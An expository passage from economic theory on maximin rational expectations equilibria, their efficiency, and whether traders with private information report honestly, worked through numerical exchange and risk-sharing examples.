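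As in Kreps's economy, the result also depends on how utility levels compare between states. If utility in state c were √z, as in the other states, both traders would rank bundles within each state as before. But Trader 2's guarantee at this price would be 1.41, and she would refuse (1.75, 0.5).

### When extra equilibria can arise

De Castro and colleagues show that the extra equilibria disappear if a trader strictly prefers any new plan that improves her outcome in one of the states she can't tell apart and leaves it unchanged in the others. Every equilibrium without measurability is then a full-information equilibrium.

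The proof supposes that an equilibrium differs from the full-information outcome in some state s. Then some trader could afford a bundle in s that she likes better than the one she gets. If she changes her plan only in s, she can still afford the whole plan, and she prefers it because her preferences respond strictly to an improvement in a single state. So the original plan can't have been optimal. The last step fails in the three-state economy because trader 2 could afford (1, 2) in state a, but putting it in her plan doesn't raise her worst outcome.

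Bayesian preferences respond strictly as long as every state has positive probability. So does Gilboa and Schmeidler's general rule, if every distribution in the trader's set gives every state positive probability. Trader 2 in Kreps's economy had such a set, because she was sure that each state had a probability of at least 1%. With the same belief here, she would refuse (1.75, 0.5) in state a, and she would still refuse it if the minimum were one in a million. The extra equilibrium exists only if a trader allows that a state she can't rule out may have a probability of exactly zero.

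Another remedy is to keep complete ignorance but change how the trader breaks ties. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) deals with games in which players know nothing about each other's preferences. The worst-case rule is often too coarse in these games too, and the equilibria based on it have almost no predictive power. Under the refined rule, players compare worst outcomes first and break ties by comparing best outcomes. With this rule, Trader 2 would insist on (1, 2) in state a, and only the efficient equilibrium would remain. The existence proof would still hold, because a plan that is no better in any state can't be preferred under this rule either. But when a trader can't distinguish between three or more states, the rule ignores the outcomes between the worst and the best, and the problem could recur in those states.

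### Three standards of efficiency

Call a trader's lowest utility over the states she can't rule out her guarantee. Like her demand, it takes into account both her private information and the price. De Castro and colleagues use several notions of efficiency. An allocation is

- ex post efficient if no other division of the goods gives some trader more utility in some state and no trader less in any state,
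- maximin efficient if no other division gives some trader a better guarantee in some state and no trader a worse one in any state,
- weakly maximin efficient if no other division gives every trader a better guarantee in every state.

The partially revealing equilibrium of the three-state economy fails the first two standards. Moving to (1.8, 1.8) and (1.2, 1.2) in state a makes both traders better off in that state. It also raises Trader 1's guarantee in a and leaves Trader 2's at 0.81.

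Yet the equilibrium is weakly maximin efficient, because an alternative would have to improve both traders' guarantees in every state. That is impossible in state b, where both know the state and have no gains from trade left. This standard is very easy to meet. Even if Trader 1 got all the loaves and Trader 2 all the cheeses in state a, leaving both with zero utility, the allocation would still be weakly maximin efficient for the same reason.

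Maximin efficiency doesn't always imply ex post efficiency either. In another of de Castro and colleagues' examples, utility is loaves times cheeses. Trader 1 owns everything in state a and nothing in c, Trader 2 owns everything in c and nothing in a, and in b each owns (2, 2). When b occurs, Trader 1 thinks it might be c and Trader 2 thinks it might be a, so each is guaranteed a utility of only zero. If they consume (1, 3) and (3, 1) in b, each has a utility of 3 instead of 4, but their guarantees stay at zero. De Castro and colleagues prove that this can't happen if at least one trader always knows which state has occurred, given some conditions on how utility rises with consumption.

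### What the theorems guarantee

The strong theorem states that a maximin REE is both ex post efficient and maximin efficient if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. each trader's utility and endowment are the same in all states that her private information doesn't separate, or
2. the price is fully revealing.

The second condition is justified because a price that reveals the state to everyone makes the equilibrium a full-information equilibrium. Each trader's guarantee then equals her utility.

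Under the first condition, a trader has the same budget and tastes in all the states she can't tell apart. If some of her bundles in these states were better than others, she could plan the best one for all of them and raise her guaranteed utility. So in equilibrium her utility is the same in all these states, and is the most she could get in any of them. The equilibrium is then a full-information equilibrium, and any improvement in the guarantees would have to improve actual utilities, which is impossible.

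The three-state economy meets neither condition. The endowments cause no problem, but Trader 2's utility is √z in state a and log(¼ + z) in state c, and the price is the same in both states.

De Castro and colleagues extend the theorem to Gilboa and Schmeidler's general rule, but the first condition is then enough only if every probability that traders consider is positive. In their counterexample, utility is √z in every state and the endowments meet the condition. Two of the three traders can't rule out state c, yet every probability distribution they consider gives it zero weight. In c, one ends up with (2.25, 0.5) and the other with (0.25, 4.5), although each could have afforded (1.25, 2.5). Trading to that bundle would raise both utilities from 1.06 to 1.77. A completely ignorant trader would not have accepted either of the inferior bundles in c, because c could be the worst state for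 her.

A further theorem shows that maximin equilibria are weakly maximin efficient under either of the two conditions above, and also if there is a state that every trader can identify, or if all traders but one are fully informed. Suppose only one trader is uninformed and some other allocation improves every guarantee in every state. The uninformed trader must be unable to afford her new plan in some state s, or she would have chosen it. The other traders know the state and prefer their new bundles, so they can't afford them in s either. The new bundles therefore cost more in s than everything the traders own, which is impossible because the bundles add up to what the traders own.

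If none of the four conditions holds, a maximin REE can fail even the weak standard. De Castro and colleagues show this with three traders and three states, where each trader confuses a different pair of states and the price is the same in every state. Suppose that in each state one trader gives up a twelfth of a unit of each good, and each of the other two receives a twelfth of a different good. Each trader gives in the state where her utility is well above her guarantee and receives in the other two, so all the guarantees rise in every state. The traders can't arrange this through the market, because an REE gives each of them a separate budget in each state, and she can't use what she gives up in one state to buy goods in another. The original equilibrium was still efficient ex post, since in each state the transfer leaves one trader worse off.

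### Kreps's economy

Something similar happens in Kreps's exchange economy. Its maximin REE gives both traders their full-information bundles, so it is ex post efficient.

De Castro and colleagues show that the allocation isn't maximin efficient by transferring a quarter of a unit of x from Trader 2 to Trader 1 in state 1.

| | Equilibrium | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Bundles in state 1 (Trader 1; Trader 2) | (1, 2); (2, 1) | (1.25, 2); (1.75, 1) |
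| Trader 1's utility in state 1 | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| Trader 2's utility in state 1 | 2.39 | 2.12 |
| Trader 2's utility in state 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Trader 2's guarantee | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Trader 1 gains, and Trader 2's guarantee doesn't change, because it is her utility in state 2. By the maximin standard, this is an improvement. But Trader 2 has lost goods and got nothing for them, and her utility in state 1 is now below the 2.31 she would have had from her endowment. The standard would allow Trader 1 to take more, until Trader 2's utility in state 1 fell to 2.

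The equilibrium is weakly maximin efficient because Trader 2 is the only trader who is not fully informed. We can also see this directly, since raising Trader 2's guarantee requires raising her utility in state 2, which is impossible without lowering Trader 1's.

The equilibria in Kreps's economy and the three-state economy both fail the maximin standard, but only the three-state equilibrium has a problem that the traders would recognise once they knew the state. In Kreps's economy, the standard itself seems to be the problem. De Castro and colleagues give an even starker example with three traders, two of whom know the state. Each owns a third of a unit of each good, and nobody trades. Taking half of what the uninformed trader owns in one state and giving it to the other two traders counts as a maximin improvement, because her worst outcome is in the other state.

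The states a trader's guarantee covers also depend on whether she has seen the price. De Castro and colleagues find that even a fully revealing equilibrium can be inefficient if efficiency is judged on private information alone. In their example, a reallocation benefits one trader in state b at the expense of two others, who are still better off in b than in a. If these two don't know which state has occurred, their guarantees stay the same. De Castro and colleagues argue that traders in a rational expectations equilibrium have already learned from the price, so the measure of efficiency should include that information. This seems correct, because in the example the two losers have learned from the price that the state is b and would notice the loss.

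### How much this adds to the Bayesian result

The strong theorem is less of an advantage over Radner's concept than it looks, because when the price is fully revealing, nobody has any uncertainty left and a maximin REE is also a Bayesian REE.

The other condition gives nearly the same result. De Castro and colleagues prove that under it, every Bayesian REE is a maximin REE, and every maximin REE in which traders get the same bundle in states they can't tell apart is a Bayesian REE. If utility is also strictly quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture of two different bundles is strictly better than the worse of the two, traders choose the same bundle in those states. So when utility is strictly quasi-concave and the strong theorem applies, a Bayesian REE with the same efficient allocation also exists.

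Bhowmik and Cao prove a version of the classic result that market equilibria are efficient, and it covers both kinds of REE in economies with infinitely many states. They assume that traders know their own utility and endowment. They note that the information in prices then plays no role, although learning from prices was the reason for introducing REE.

Strict quasi-concavity does matter. If Trader 2's utility in Kreps's economy is changed to x + y in both states, her tastes and endowment no longer vary, and Trader 1 knows the state, so the strong theorem applies. At any price other than 1, Trader 2 wants only the cheaper good, and the market can't clear. At a price of 1, Trader 1 orders 1 unit of x in state 1 and 2 units in state 2, so Trader 2 must take (2, 1) in state 1 and (1, 2) in state 2, at the same price and with the same information. A Bayesian REE doesn't allow that, so none exists,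 while the maximin REE exists and is ex post efficient. But Trader 2 is indifferent between the two bundles in either state, whatever she thinks about the probabilities. A Bayesian would also accept them if the definition let her, so dropping the measurability requirement would be enough here without the maximin rule.

The worst-case rule can also remove an inefficient equilibrium. In one version of Radner's asset market, Trader 1's weight on the first asset is 0.4 in both states, while Trader 2's is 0.6 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2. This market has two Bayesian REEs. In the non-revealing one, Trader 2 holds the same assets in both states. This is inefficient, because in state 1 both traders would gain if she swapped some of the second asset for the first.

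With maximin traders, that equilibrium no longer exists. If the price is 0.5 in both states, Trader 2's worse state is state 1, where her best holdings are 1.2 units of the first asset and 0.8 of the second, for a utility of about 0.02. Trader 1 wants the same holdings in both states, so Trader 2 would have to hold 1.2 and 0.8 in state 2 as well. There they give her only about −0.10, less than the 0.02 she can guarantee herself. No other common price works either, so the only maximin REE is the fully revealing one, which is efficient.

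## A risk-sharing economy that tests whether maximin traders report honestly

The auctioneer in a maximin REE learns from the traders' plans which bundles to deliver, so it matters whether traders report honestly. De Castro and colleagues test this with an economy structured like the grain economy, but with harvests of 20 units instead of 5.

| | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1's harvest | 20 | 20 | 0 |
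| Trader 2's harvest | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Each trader's consumption if they share | 20 | 10 | 10 |

As before, Trader 1 can't tell a from b, Trader 2 can't tell a from c, and utility is the square root of the grain consumed. The traders agree that if only one of them has a harvest, she gives half of it to the other. If the states are equally likely, this raises each trader's expected utility from 2.98 to 3.60.

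In state a, both traders have 20 units of grain and neither owes anything. But Trader 1 can claim that her harvest failed. Trader 2 would also have 20 units in state c, so she can't detect the lie and hands over 10. Trader 1 ends up with 30 units instead of 20, and her utility rises from 4.47 to 5.48.

No other risk-sharing agreement would do better. Trader 1 must receive at least as much in a as in c, or she would report a as c. Trader 2 must receive at least as much in a as in b, or she would report a as b. Whatever one trader receives in a, the other hands over, so their receipts in a add up to zero. The insurance payments in b and c therefore can't add up to more than zero. Neither can be negative, because a trader without grain has nothing to hand over, so both are zero and the only honest arrangement is not to trade.

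### When a lie counts as profitable

Stefan Krasa and Yannelis gave the standard definition of honesty for groups in 1994. An allocation x is coalitional incentive compatible if there is no group of traders and no pair of states a and b for which

- nobody outside the group can tell a from b,
- each member i can carry out the trades meant for b when the true state is a, so that eᵢ(a) + xᵢ(b) − eᵢ(b) contains no negative quantities, and
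- each member prefers that bundle in a to xᵢ(a).

The definition covers groups because an agreement can be safe against a lie by any one trader and still fail when several lie together. In another example from de Castro and colleagues, Trader 1 knows nothing about the state, Trader 2 can recognise state c, and Trader 3 always knows the state. Trader 1 should get 8 units of the first good in both states b and c, but 13 units of the second good in c and only 5 in b. If c occurs, Trader 3 can't claim on her own that it is b, because Trader 2 can tell that it is c. If both claim it is b, they keep 8 units of the second good that they owe Trader 1, and both gain.

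The maximin version of the definition changes only the last condition. Each member now compares the guarantee from her original plan with the guarantee she would have if she replaced only her bundle for state a with the one she would get by lying. The lie counts only if it raises her guarantee.

In the risk-sharing economy, lying doesn't raise Trader 1's guarantee, which is the lowest utility she could get. When she has a harvest, the state is a or b. If she is honest, she gets 20 units in a and 10 in b, so her guarantee is √10. If she lies in a, she gets 30 units there but still 10 in b, so her guarantee is still √10. De Castro and colleagues show more generally that a lie can raise a trader's guarantee only if the true state is the single worst one among those she can't rule out.

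Trader 1's honesty therefore depends on a tie between lying and telling the truth. Lying would make her better off in a and no worse off in b, but she ignores the gain in a. She would lie if she were sure that a had a probability of at least 1%, or if she broke ties by comparing best outcomes. Either change would also have removed the inefficient equilibrium in the economy with loaves and cheeses, because the same indifference that keeps Trader 1 honest allowed that equilibrium. *Full implementation under ambiguity* (2021) notes that earlier papers on maximin traders make assumptions about which equilibrium the traders select.

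Whether Trader 1 lies also depends on what happens when her lie is detected. She can't tell a from b, so if she claims a failed harvest in a, she must claim it in b too. In b Trader 2 has no grain, so she knows that Trader 1 must have some. The maximin definition leaves Trader 1 with 10 units in b, as if she had to honour the agreement there anyway. Guo and Yannelis (2020), in *Incentive compatibility under ambiguity*, mention two other rules that economists have used for conflicting reports, which are to cancel all trade or to destroy everyone's endowment.

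| Trader 1's report, and what follows if the reports conflict | Units in a and b | Expected utility | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20 and 10 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Lie, and the agreed trade for b goes ahead | 30 and 10 | 4.32 | 3.16 |
| Lie, and nobody trades | 30 and 20 | 4.97 | 4.47 |
| Lie, and everyone loses her endowment | 30 and 0 | 2.74 | 0 |

A maximin Trader 1 lies as readily as a Bayesian one if conflicting reports only cancel the trade, and both are honest if she loses everything when reports conflict. The two behave differently only under the rule built into the definition.

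### Honesty in a market equilibrium

The sharing agreement isn't a rational expectations equilibrium (REE), because with one good per state every such equilibrium leaves the traders with their endowments. De Castro and colleagues prove that every maximin REE is maximin coalitional incentive compatible, provided that traders use the price as well as their private information to detect lies.

Suppose a group could gain in state a by reporting b. The traders outside the group can't tell a from b even after seeing the prices, so the prices must be the same in both states. Now suppose each member revises her equilibrium plan only in a, where she makes the trades meant for b. This plan would give her a better guarantee, so she would have chosen it if she could afford it. The trades meant for b must therefore exceed her budget in a. But she could afford them in b at the same prices, which is a contradiction.

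When prices are the same across states, a trader who lies can only make trades she could have made without lying. In Kreps's exchange economy, the price is 1 in both states and Trader 1 knows the state. Reporting the wrong state lowers her utility from 2 to 1.69 in state 1 and from 2.39 to 2 in state 2, so she strictly prefers to be honest.

The proof relies on the budget constraint. In a full-information equilibrium, each trader already has the best bundle she can afford in each state, so she has no reason to lie at equal prices, whatever her attitude to uncertainty. The worst-case rule matters only for the additional maximin equilibria, such as the inefficient one with loaves and cheeses.

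The proviso about prices is essential. De Castro and colleagues take a two-good economy from Glycopantis, Muir and Yannelis, in which only Trader 2's private information distinguishes state a from state b. Trader 2 has 10 units of the second good in a and 7 in b. By claiming b when the state is a, she could raise her utility from 4.85 to 5.29. The equilibrium price differs between the two states, so if Trader 1 had seen the price, she would detect the lie. Otherwise she would believe it. Whether she has seen the price depends on how the market is organised, which the equilibrium concept does not specify.

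De Castro and colleagues also offer a weaker test, which this equilibrium passes. Under it, a lie counts only if the traders outside the lying group would be equally happy with the true bundle and the false one, because otherwise they might notice. That restriction is hard to justify here, because the lie would give Trader 1 exactly the bundle she expects in b, and she thinks b is possible.

### When every efficient allocation is honest

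Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson showed in 1983 that efficiency and honesty can conflict when people maximise expected utility. In *Uncertainty, efficiency and incentive compatibility* (2018), de Castro and Yannelis identify the preferences that avoid this conflict. They consider traders who can compare any two plans, whose rankings are consistent and change smoothly, and who prefer more to less. For such traders, every efficient allocation is incentive compatible if and only if they have maximin preferences, which rank plans by their worst outcome. An allocation is efficient here if no alternative gives one trader a plan she ranks higher without giving another a plan he ranks lower, given what each privately knows.

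Guo and Yannelis prove that maximin preferences are sufficient for honest reporting under any efficient allocation, assuming that each trader's tastes and endowment depend only on what she can observe. Suppose an allocation is efficient, but Trader 1 can raise her guarantee by lying. The allocation her lie would produce uses exactly the goods available, because the trades for the reported state balance. It gives Trader 1 a higher guarantee. In each state, it gives every other trader a bundle that she would have received under the original allocation in some state she can't rule out, so her guarantee is no lower than before. The new allocation therefore improves on the original one, which can't have been efficient.

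This argument uses the worst-case rule only for the traders who believe the lie. The liar could have almost any preferences, as long as she gains by her own measure. In a small example economy, Trader 1 harvests 20 units in a good year and 10 in a bad one, and only she sees which it is. Trader 2 always harvests 10. They agree that Trader 1 will give 5 units to Trader 2 in a good year.

Trader 1 can always say that the year was bad and keep the 5 units. If Trader 2 is Bayesian, the agreement is still efficient, because any change that leaves Trader 1 no worse off in either year gives Trader 2 no more in either, and any loss lowers her expected utility. Efficiency therefore conflicts with honesty in the Bayesian case. If Trader 2 is a maximin trader, her guarantee is √10 with or without the 5 units. Giving them back to Trader 1 then counts as an improvement, so the agreement isn't efficient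 and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The same economy shows why, under any other preferences, some efficient arrangement rewards lying. If Trader 2 doesn't rank plans by their worst outcome, there is some plan that she strictly prefers to getting its worst outcome for certain. Suppose she is promised that plan, trimmed until any further cut would make her worse off, and Trader 1, who alone sees the state, supplies the goods and keeps the rest. This arrangement is efficient, but when the state entitles Trader 2 to more than the worst outcome, Trader 1 gains by claiming that the worst state has occurred.

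So the conflict disappears partly because the standard of efficiency has changed. By the maximin standard, Trader 2 is no worse off when she loses 5 units in a good year. The same standard counted taking a quarter of a unit of x from Trader 2 in Kreps's economy as an improvement. Holmström and Myerson's conflict remains for anyone who thinks such losses matter.

The assumption that traders know their own tastes also matters. An example is Kreps's economy with Trader 2's weight on log x in state 1 increased to 2.5 and the goods divided as follows.

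| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader 1's bundle | (0.86, 2.5) | (2, 0.59) |
| Trader 2's bundle | (2.14, 0.5) | (1, 2.41) |
| Trader 2's utility | 2.41 | 2.41 |

This allocation is maximin efficient, since no gains from trade remain in either state and Trader 2's guarantee would fall if she lost anything in either. But in state 2, Trader 1 can report state 1 and get (0.86, 2.5), which raises her utility from 1.98 to 2.19. Trader 2 then gets a bundle that suits her in state 1 but gives her a utility of only 1.26 in state 2, far below her guarantee. The theorem about market equilibria doesn't need the assumption, so the maximin REEs of this economy still pass the test.

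### Side payments and coin tosses

Guo and Yannelis ask what happens if liars can make transfers to each other. In their example, three traders each own 2 units in each of four states. Trader 1 knows whether the state is one of the first two or the last two, Trader 2 knows whether its number is odd or even, and Trader 3 knows nothing. Trader 1 receives one unit from each of the others in states 1 and 4, and gives each of them one unit in states 2 and 3.

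Neither Trader 1 nor Trader 2 can raise her guaranteed minimum by lying alone, because a lie only swaps her good and bad states. But together they can always report state 1. Trader 3 then gives up a unit every time, Trader 1 passes 1.5 units to Trader 2, and Traders 1 and 2 are each certain to have 2.5 units.

Guo and Yannelis therefore propose a stricter test, in which no group may gain by combining false reports with side payments. They prove that an allocation passes if and only if it is maximin efficient. An allocation that passes is efficient almost by definition, because the test also rejects any allocation that a group could improve by side payments alone, with everyone reporting honestly, and the whole economy could improve any inefficient allocation in that way. The proof that every efficient allocation passes extends the proof above from one liar to a group.

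The same example illustrates a worry about the worst-case rule that Howard Raiffa raised in 1961. If Trader 1 is honest, she gets 4 units in state 1 and 0 in state 2. If she lies, she gets 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, so her worst case is 0 either way. If she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to lie, her expected utility is ½ × √4 = 1 in both states. A maximin trader may therefore prefer to lie at random even when she wouldn't lie for certain.

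Liu, Song and Yannelis (2020), in *Randomization under ambiguity*, show that efficient allocations are immune to random lies if utility is concave. A trader who believes a random lie faces a lottery over bundles she already thought possible, so her expected utility in any state is at least her old guarantee, and the earlier proof still works. The agreement in the example isn't efficient, since not trading would guarantee everyone 2 units. Whether randomizing helps depends on whether the trader imagines the worst case being fixed before or after the randomization, but the result holds in both cases.

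### Is complete ignorance too pessimistic?

Critics of the model have said that it makes traders too pessimistic and that traders should consider a smaller set of probabilities, as some models of asset markets allow. That would make lying worthwhile again. Suppose Trader 1 has a harvest and thinks the probability of state a is between 0.4 and 0.6. Her lowest expected utility is 3.69 if she is honest and 4.09 if she lies and still has to honour the agreement in state b. The theorem of De Castro and Yannelis is an if-and-only-if result, so no milder form of caution ensures honest reporting under every efficient allocation.

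De Castro and colleagues give three replies. First, they argue that a trader's partition describes everything she knows. If she had some idea of the odds within a group of states, the partition would leave out part of her information. They cite John Milnor, who observed in 1954 that when a player knows only bounds on the probabilities, one can construct a new game about which she knows nothing.

Milnor's construction works for Trader 1. It treats "a has probability 0.4" and "a has probability 0.6" as two new states and supposes she has no idea which is true. Her worst outcome in the new game is her lowest expected utility in the old one. But her ranking of plans hasn't changed, so she still prefers 4.09 to 3.69 and still lies. The construction supports worst-case reasoning in general, but not the claim that it makes people honest. This reply also fits the risk-sharing example poorly, because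 de Castro and colleagues describe its three states as equally probable, and a trader who knew that would have more information than her partition gives her.

Their second reply is that economists often use unrealistic assumptions to capture something real in a simple way, and that people are often indifferent when they have no good reason to prefer one option to another. Such indifference is plausible when each option is better in some state and nobody knows the odds. Trader 1's choice is different, because lying gives her 10 more units in one state and leaves her no worse off in the other. A slight dislike of lying would break the tie in favour of honesty, but the model doesn't include one.

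The third reply is that when a trading partner has an incentive to mislead you, following the maximin rule and preparing for the worst they might report is a way to avoid being cheated, not pessimism. It would be pessimistic if the uncertainty came only from nature, which has no such incentive. De Castro and colleagues add that a Bayesian has to put probabilities on states she knows nothing about, and these may be far from the truth.

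This argument is the most persuasive of the three, and the economy with good and bad years shows why. A Trader 2 who counts only on her own 10 units won't give anything up for a promise that Trader 1 can break at will. But the argument concerns only promises that nobody can check, while the model applies the maximin rule to every kind of uncertainty. In Kreps's economy, Trader 2 doesn't know how much she will like x. Trader 1 has no reason to deceive her at the equilibrium price, yet she still judges every plan by its worst state.

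## Can a trading game produce the equilibrium? The economy of Glycopantis, Muir and Yannelis

An REE specifies prices and trades that are consistent with each other, but not the steps by which traders arrive at them. Dubey, Geanakoplos and Shubik object that it is hard to think of steps that would work. A price can reflect a trader's information only after she has acted on that information, yet in an REE everyone learns from the price before placing the orders that determine it.

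In the example of the asset worth 10 or 20, the equilibrium price reveals what Trader 1 knows even though she hasn't traded. Dubey, Geanakoplos and Shubik prefer a game in which traders submit their orders first, the orders determine the price, and traders can use what it reveals only in the next round. The first price would then be 12.5 or 17.5, and Trader 1 would earn 6.25 at Trader 2's expense before Trader 2 had learned anything. She would therefore profit from her information, unlike informed traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's market when the price reveals everything. Their objection to the equilibrium also applies when traders are maximin, since they too see the price before they submit their plans.

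One reply is that traders can submit a list of orders, one for each possible price, much like limit orders on a stock exchange, so that their orders respond to a price nobody has seen yet. This solves the timing problem, but traders know different things and may gain by misreporting what they know. Glycopantis and colleagues test whether traders would be honest in an economy where an equilibrium exists.

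### The economy and the lie

The goods can again be loaves and cheeses. Utility in every state is the square root of the product of loaves and cheeses, and the three states are equally likely. Each trader sees only her own endowment, so Trader 1 can't tell a from b and Trader 2 can't tell b from c.

| | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1's endowment | (7, 1) | (7, 1) | (4, 1) |
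| Trader 2's endowment | (1, 10) | (1, 7) | (1, 7) |
| Equilibrium price of a cheese, in loaves | 8/11 | 1 | 5/8 |
| Trader 1's equilibrium bundle | (3.86, 5.31) | (4, 4) | (2.31, 3.70) |
| Trader 2's equilibrium bundle | (4.14, 5.69) | (4, 4) | (2.69, 4.30) |
| Trader 1's utility, before and after trade | 2.65, 4.53 | 2.65, 4 | 2, 2.93 |
| Trader 2's utility, before and after trade | 3.16, 4.85 | 2.65, 4 | 2.65, 3.40 |

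Both traders spend half their wealth on each good, so the price of a cheese is the total number of loaves divided by the total number of cheeses. The three prices differ, so this is a fully revealing REE, and therefore also a maximin REE. It is the only Bayesian REE.

Now suppose the state is a, and Trader 2 hides 3 of her 10 cheeses and reports "b or c". Trader 1 has seen "a or b", so she concludes that the state is b and makes the trade for b, giving 3 loaves for 3 cheeses. Trader 1 ends up with (4, 4), worth 4 instead of 4.53. Trader 2 ends up with (4, 7), counting the hidden cheeses, which is worth 5.29 instead of 4.85.

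Trader 2's lie raises the price of a cheese from 8/11 of a loaf to a whole loaf, just as a seller can raise a price by holding back supply. In an REE she takes the price as given, so she doesn't consider this effect. If there were a thousand copies of each trader, and everyone but her submitted honest lists of orders, hiding 3 cheeses would leave the price at about 8/11 and her utility would fall to 4.68. So the example is partly about market power, which mostly disappears in the larger market.

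Worst-case reasoning doesn't make Trader 2 honest either, because she knows that the state is a and her guarantee is simply her utility.

### A weaker test of honesty

The weaker test of de Castro and colleagues does not count this lie, because Trader 1 would prefer her bundle for a to her bundle for b. They prove that a maximin REE always passes this test if each trader's endowment depends only on what she can observe, and if either her tastes do too or the price is fully revealing.

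No group can gain from a lie that leaves everyone else exactly as well off, because the equilibrium is ex post efficient under either condition. The trades for the reported state are feasible in the true state, so such a lie would make the group better off without making anyone worse off, which efficiency rules out.

That last step doesn't use prices or budgets, so any ex post efficient allocation passes the honesty test if the traders' endowments meet the condition. The test ignores any lie that makes another trader worse off, so passing it is only weak evidence that people will be honest. Even the agreement to share harvests of 20 units passes, because Trader 1's lie makes Trader 2 worse off.

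### The reports as a game

Glycopantis and colleagues turn the reports into a game. Nature picks the state, Trader 1 makes a report, and Trader 2 hears it before making her own. A contract signed beforehand fixes what happens after each pair of reports. If the reports are consistent with only one state, the traders generally make the equilibrium trades for it. If Trader 1 reports "c" and Trader 2 reports "a", which can't both be true, nobody trades. The table gives the utilities of Trader 1 and Trader 2, in that order.

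| Trader 1's report; Trader 2's report | True state a | True state b | True state c |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a or b"; "a" | 4.53, 4.85 | 4.53, 3.33 | 2, 2.65 |
| "a or b"; "b or c" | 4, 5.29 | 4, 4 | 2, 4 |
| "c"; "a" | 2.65, 3.16 | 2.65, 2.65 | 2, 2.65 |
| "c"; "b or c" | 2.93, 3.40 | 4.43, 3.40 | 2.93, 3.40 |

(In the bottom left cell both traders have lied, and they throw away the 3 loaves and 3 cheeses that the reported state doesn't account for.)

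Glycopantis, Muir and Yannelis look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each player's choice must be best given her beliefs about the state at every point where she might have to choose, including points that play never reaches. Her beliefs must follow from the other player's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

The condition on unreached points excludes empty threats. For example, Trader 2 could threaten to answer "c" with "a". In state c, Trader 1 would then get 2 whatever she reported, so she might as well report "a or b", which gives Trader 2 a utility of 4. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing her own strategy. But if Trader 1 did report "c", carrying out the threat would leave Trader 2 with 2.65 instead of 3.40, so she wouldn't do it.

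The game is easy to solve by working backward from Trader 2's report, which comes last. Whatever the state and whatever Trader 1 has reported, Trader 2 gets more from reporting "b or c" than from reporting "a". She therefore always reports "b or c", which is a lie in state a. When Trader 1 has seen "a or b", she reports it truthfully, because the truth gives her 4 for certain and claiming c gives her 3.68 on average. She is also truthful in state c, where the truth gives her 2.93 and a lie gives her 2.

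This is the only perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and it differs from the REE in state a. Trader 1's expected utility is 3.64 instead of 3.82, and Trader 2's is 4.23 instead of 4.08. Without trade they would get only 2.43 and 2.82, so both would sign the contract even knowing that one of them will sometimes cheat.

Changing the order of play doesn't help. If the traders report simultaneously, the outcome is the same. If Trader 2 reports first, that outcome is still an equilibrium, but there are two others. In one, Trader 2 is honest in state a because Trader 1 would answer "b or c" with "c". But then a Trader 1 who has seen "a or b" can infer from the report "b or c" that the state is b, and she lies, because claiming c gives her 4.43 instead of 4. In the other, both lie at random, with Trader 2 lying in state a about 40% of the time and Trader 1 answering "b or c" with a false "c" about 23%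 of the time.

Changing the contract rules that Glycopantis and colleagues chose would not produce the REE as long as the traders know only their own endowments and correctly anticipate each other's strategies. In state a, Trader 2 can always play as she would in b. Trader 1 plays the same way in both states, so the trades would then be those for b and Trader 2 would again end up with (4, 7).

Conversely, Kreps's economy has no Bayesian REE, but Trader 1 has no reason to lie about the state. So a game where she announces the state and the traders make the trades specified for it produces the full-information outcome, even with Bayesian players.

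### The private core

Glycopantis and colleagues conclude that the private core describes contracts under asymmetric information better than the rational expectations equilibrium does. Traders agree on a private core allocation before anyone knows the state. Each trader must get the same bundle in states that her private information doesn't distinguish, and no group can make all its members better off by trading among themselves under the same restriction.

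In the economy with the hidden cheeses, one such allocation gives Trader 1 the bundle (5.5, 5.5) in a and b and (2.5, 5.5) in c. Trader 2 gets (2.5, 5.5) in a and (2.5, 2.5) in b and c. Trader 2 gives up 4.5 cheeses for 1.5 loaves in both a and b, so she can't gain by reporting one state as the other. Trader 1 can't tell a from b, so her bundle must be the same in both, which keeps the trade from depending on something only Trader 2 knows.

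Trader 1's expected utility is 4.90, well above the 3.82 she gets in the REE, and Glycopantis and colleagues ask why she should agree to the REE. Trader 2 could ask the same about this allocation, which gives her only 2.90 instead of 4.08. (They put her total over the three states at 8.10, but the bundles give 8.71. With 8.10 she would be worse off than without trade, and the allocation wouldn't be in the private core.)

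The private core also exists in Kreps's economy, but there it is the no-trade allocation. Trader 2 must get the same bundle in both states, so Trader 1 must too. The two have identical tastes when averaged over the states, so they gain nothing by trading.

Unlike an REE, it can reward a trader for her information. In another of their examples, two traders have harvests like those in the grain economy, but of 8 units, and a third has no grain but always knows the state. Her knowledge lets the other two insure each other, and she receives 3.2 units when both harvests succeed. In an REE she would get nothing, because she has nothing to sell.

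### Maximin players

A game implements an allocation if its equilibrium produces that allocation in every state. Zhiwei Liu showed in 2016 that maximin REE can be implemented, using a different equilibrium concept from the one Glycopantis and colleagues used. The approach goes back to Liu and Yannelis's *Implementation under ambiguity* (2013), which starts from allocations rather than prices.

In their game, each trader learns which group of states in her partition contains the true state, then submits a sealed report. The reports are all opened at once, and the goods change hands according to them. In a maximin equilibrium, each trader chooses the report whose worst-case outcome is best for her, taking the worst case over both the states she can't rule out and all the reports the others might submit.

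Glycopantis, Muir and Yannelis use the grain economy with harvests of 5 units. Trader 1 consumes 5, 4 and 1 units in states a, b and c, and Trader 2 consumes 5, 1 and 4. Each trader's expected utility, calculated using the worst state in each group of states the trader cannot tell apart, rises from 1.49 to 1.67. Radner's 1968 contract gave the same expected utility but threw away 2 units in state a.

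As with the harvests of 20 units, the traders put true reports in their envelopes if everyone loses their grain when reports conflict, but not if a conflict only cancels the trade.

The rule for conflicting reports also matters in the economy with the hidden cheeses. Under the contract of Glycopantis and colleagues, a maximin Trader 2 still lies in state a, but changing that rule makes her honest.

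| Trader 2's report in state a | If Trader 1 reports "a or b" | If Trader 1 reports "c" | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 4.85 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| "b or c" | 5.29 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
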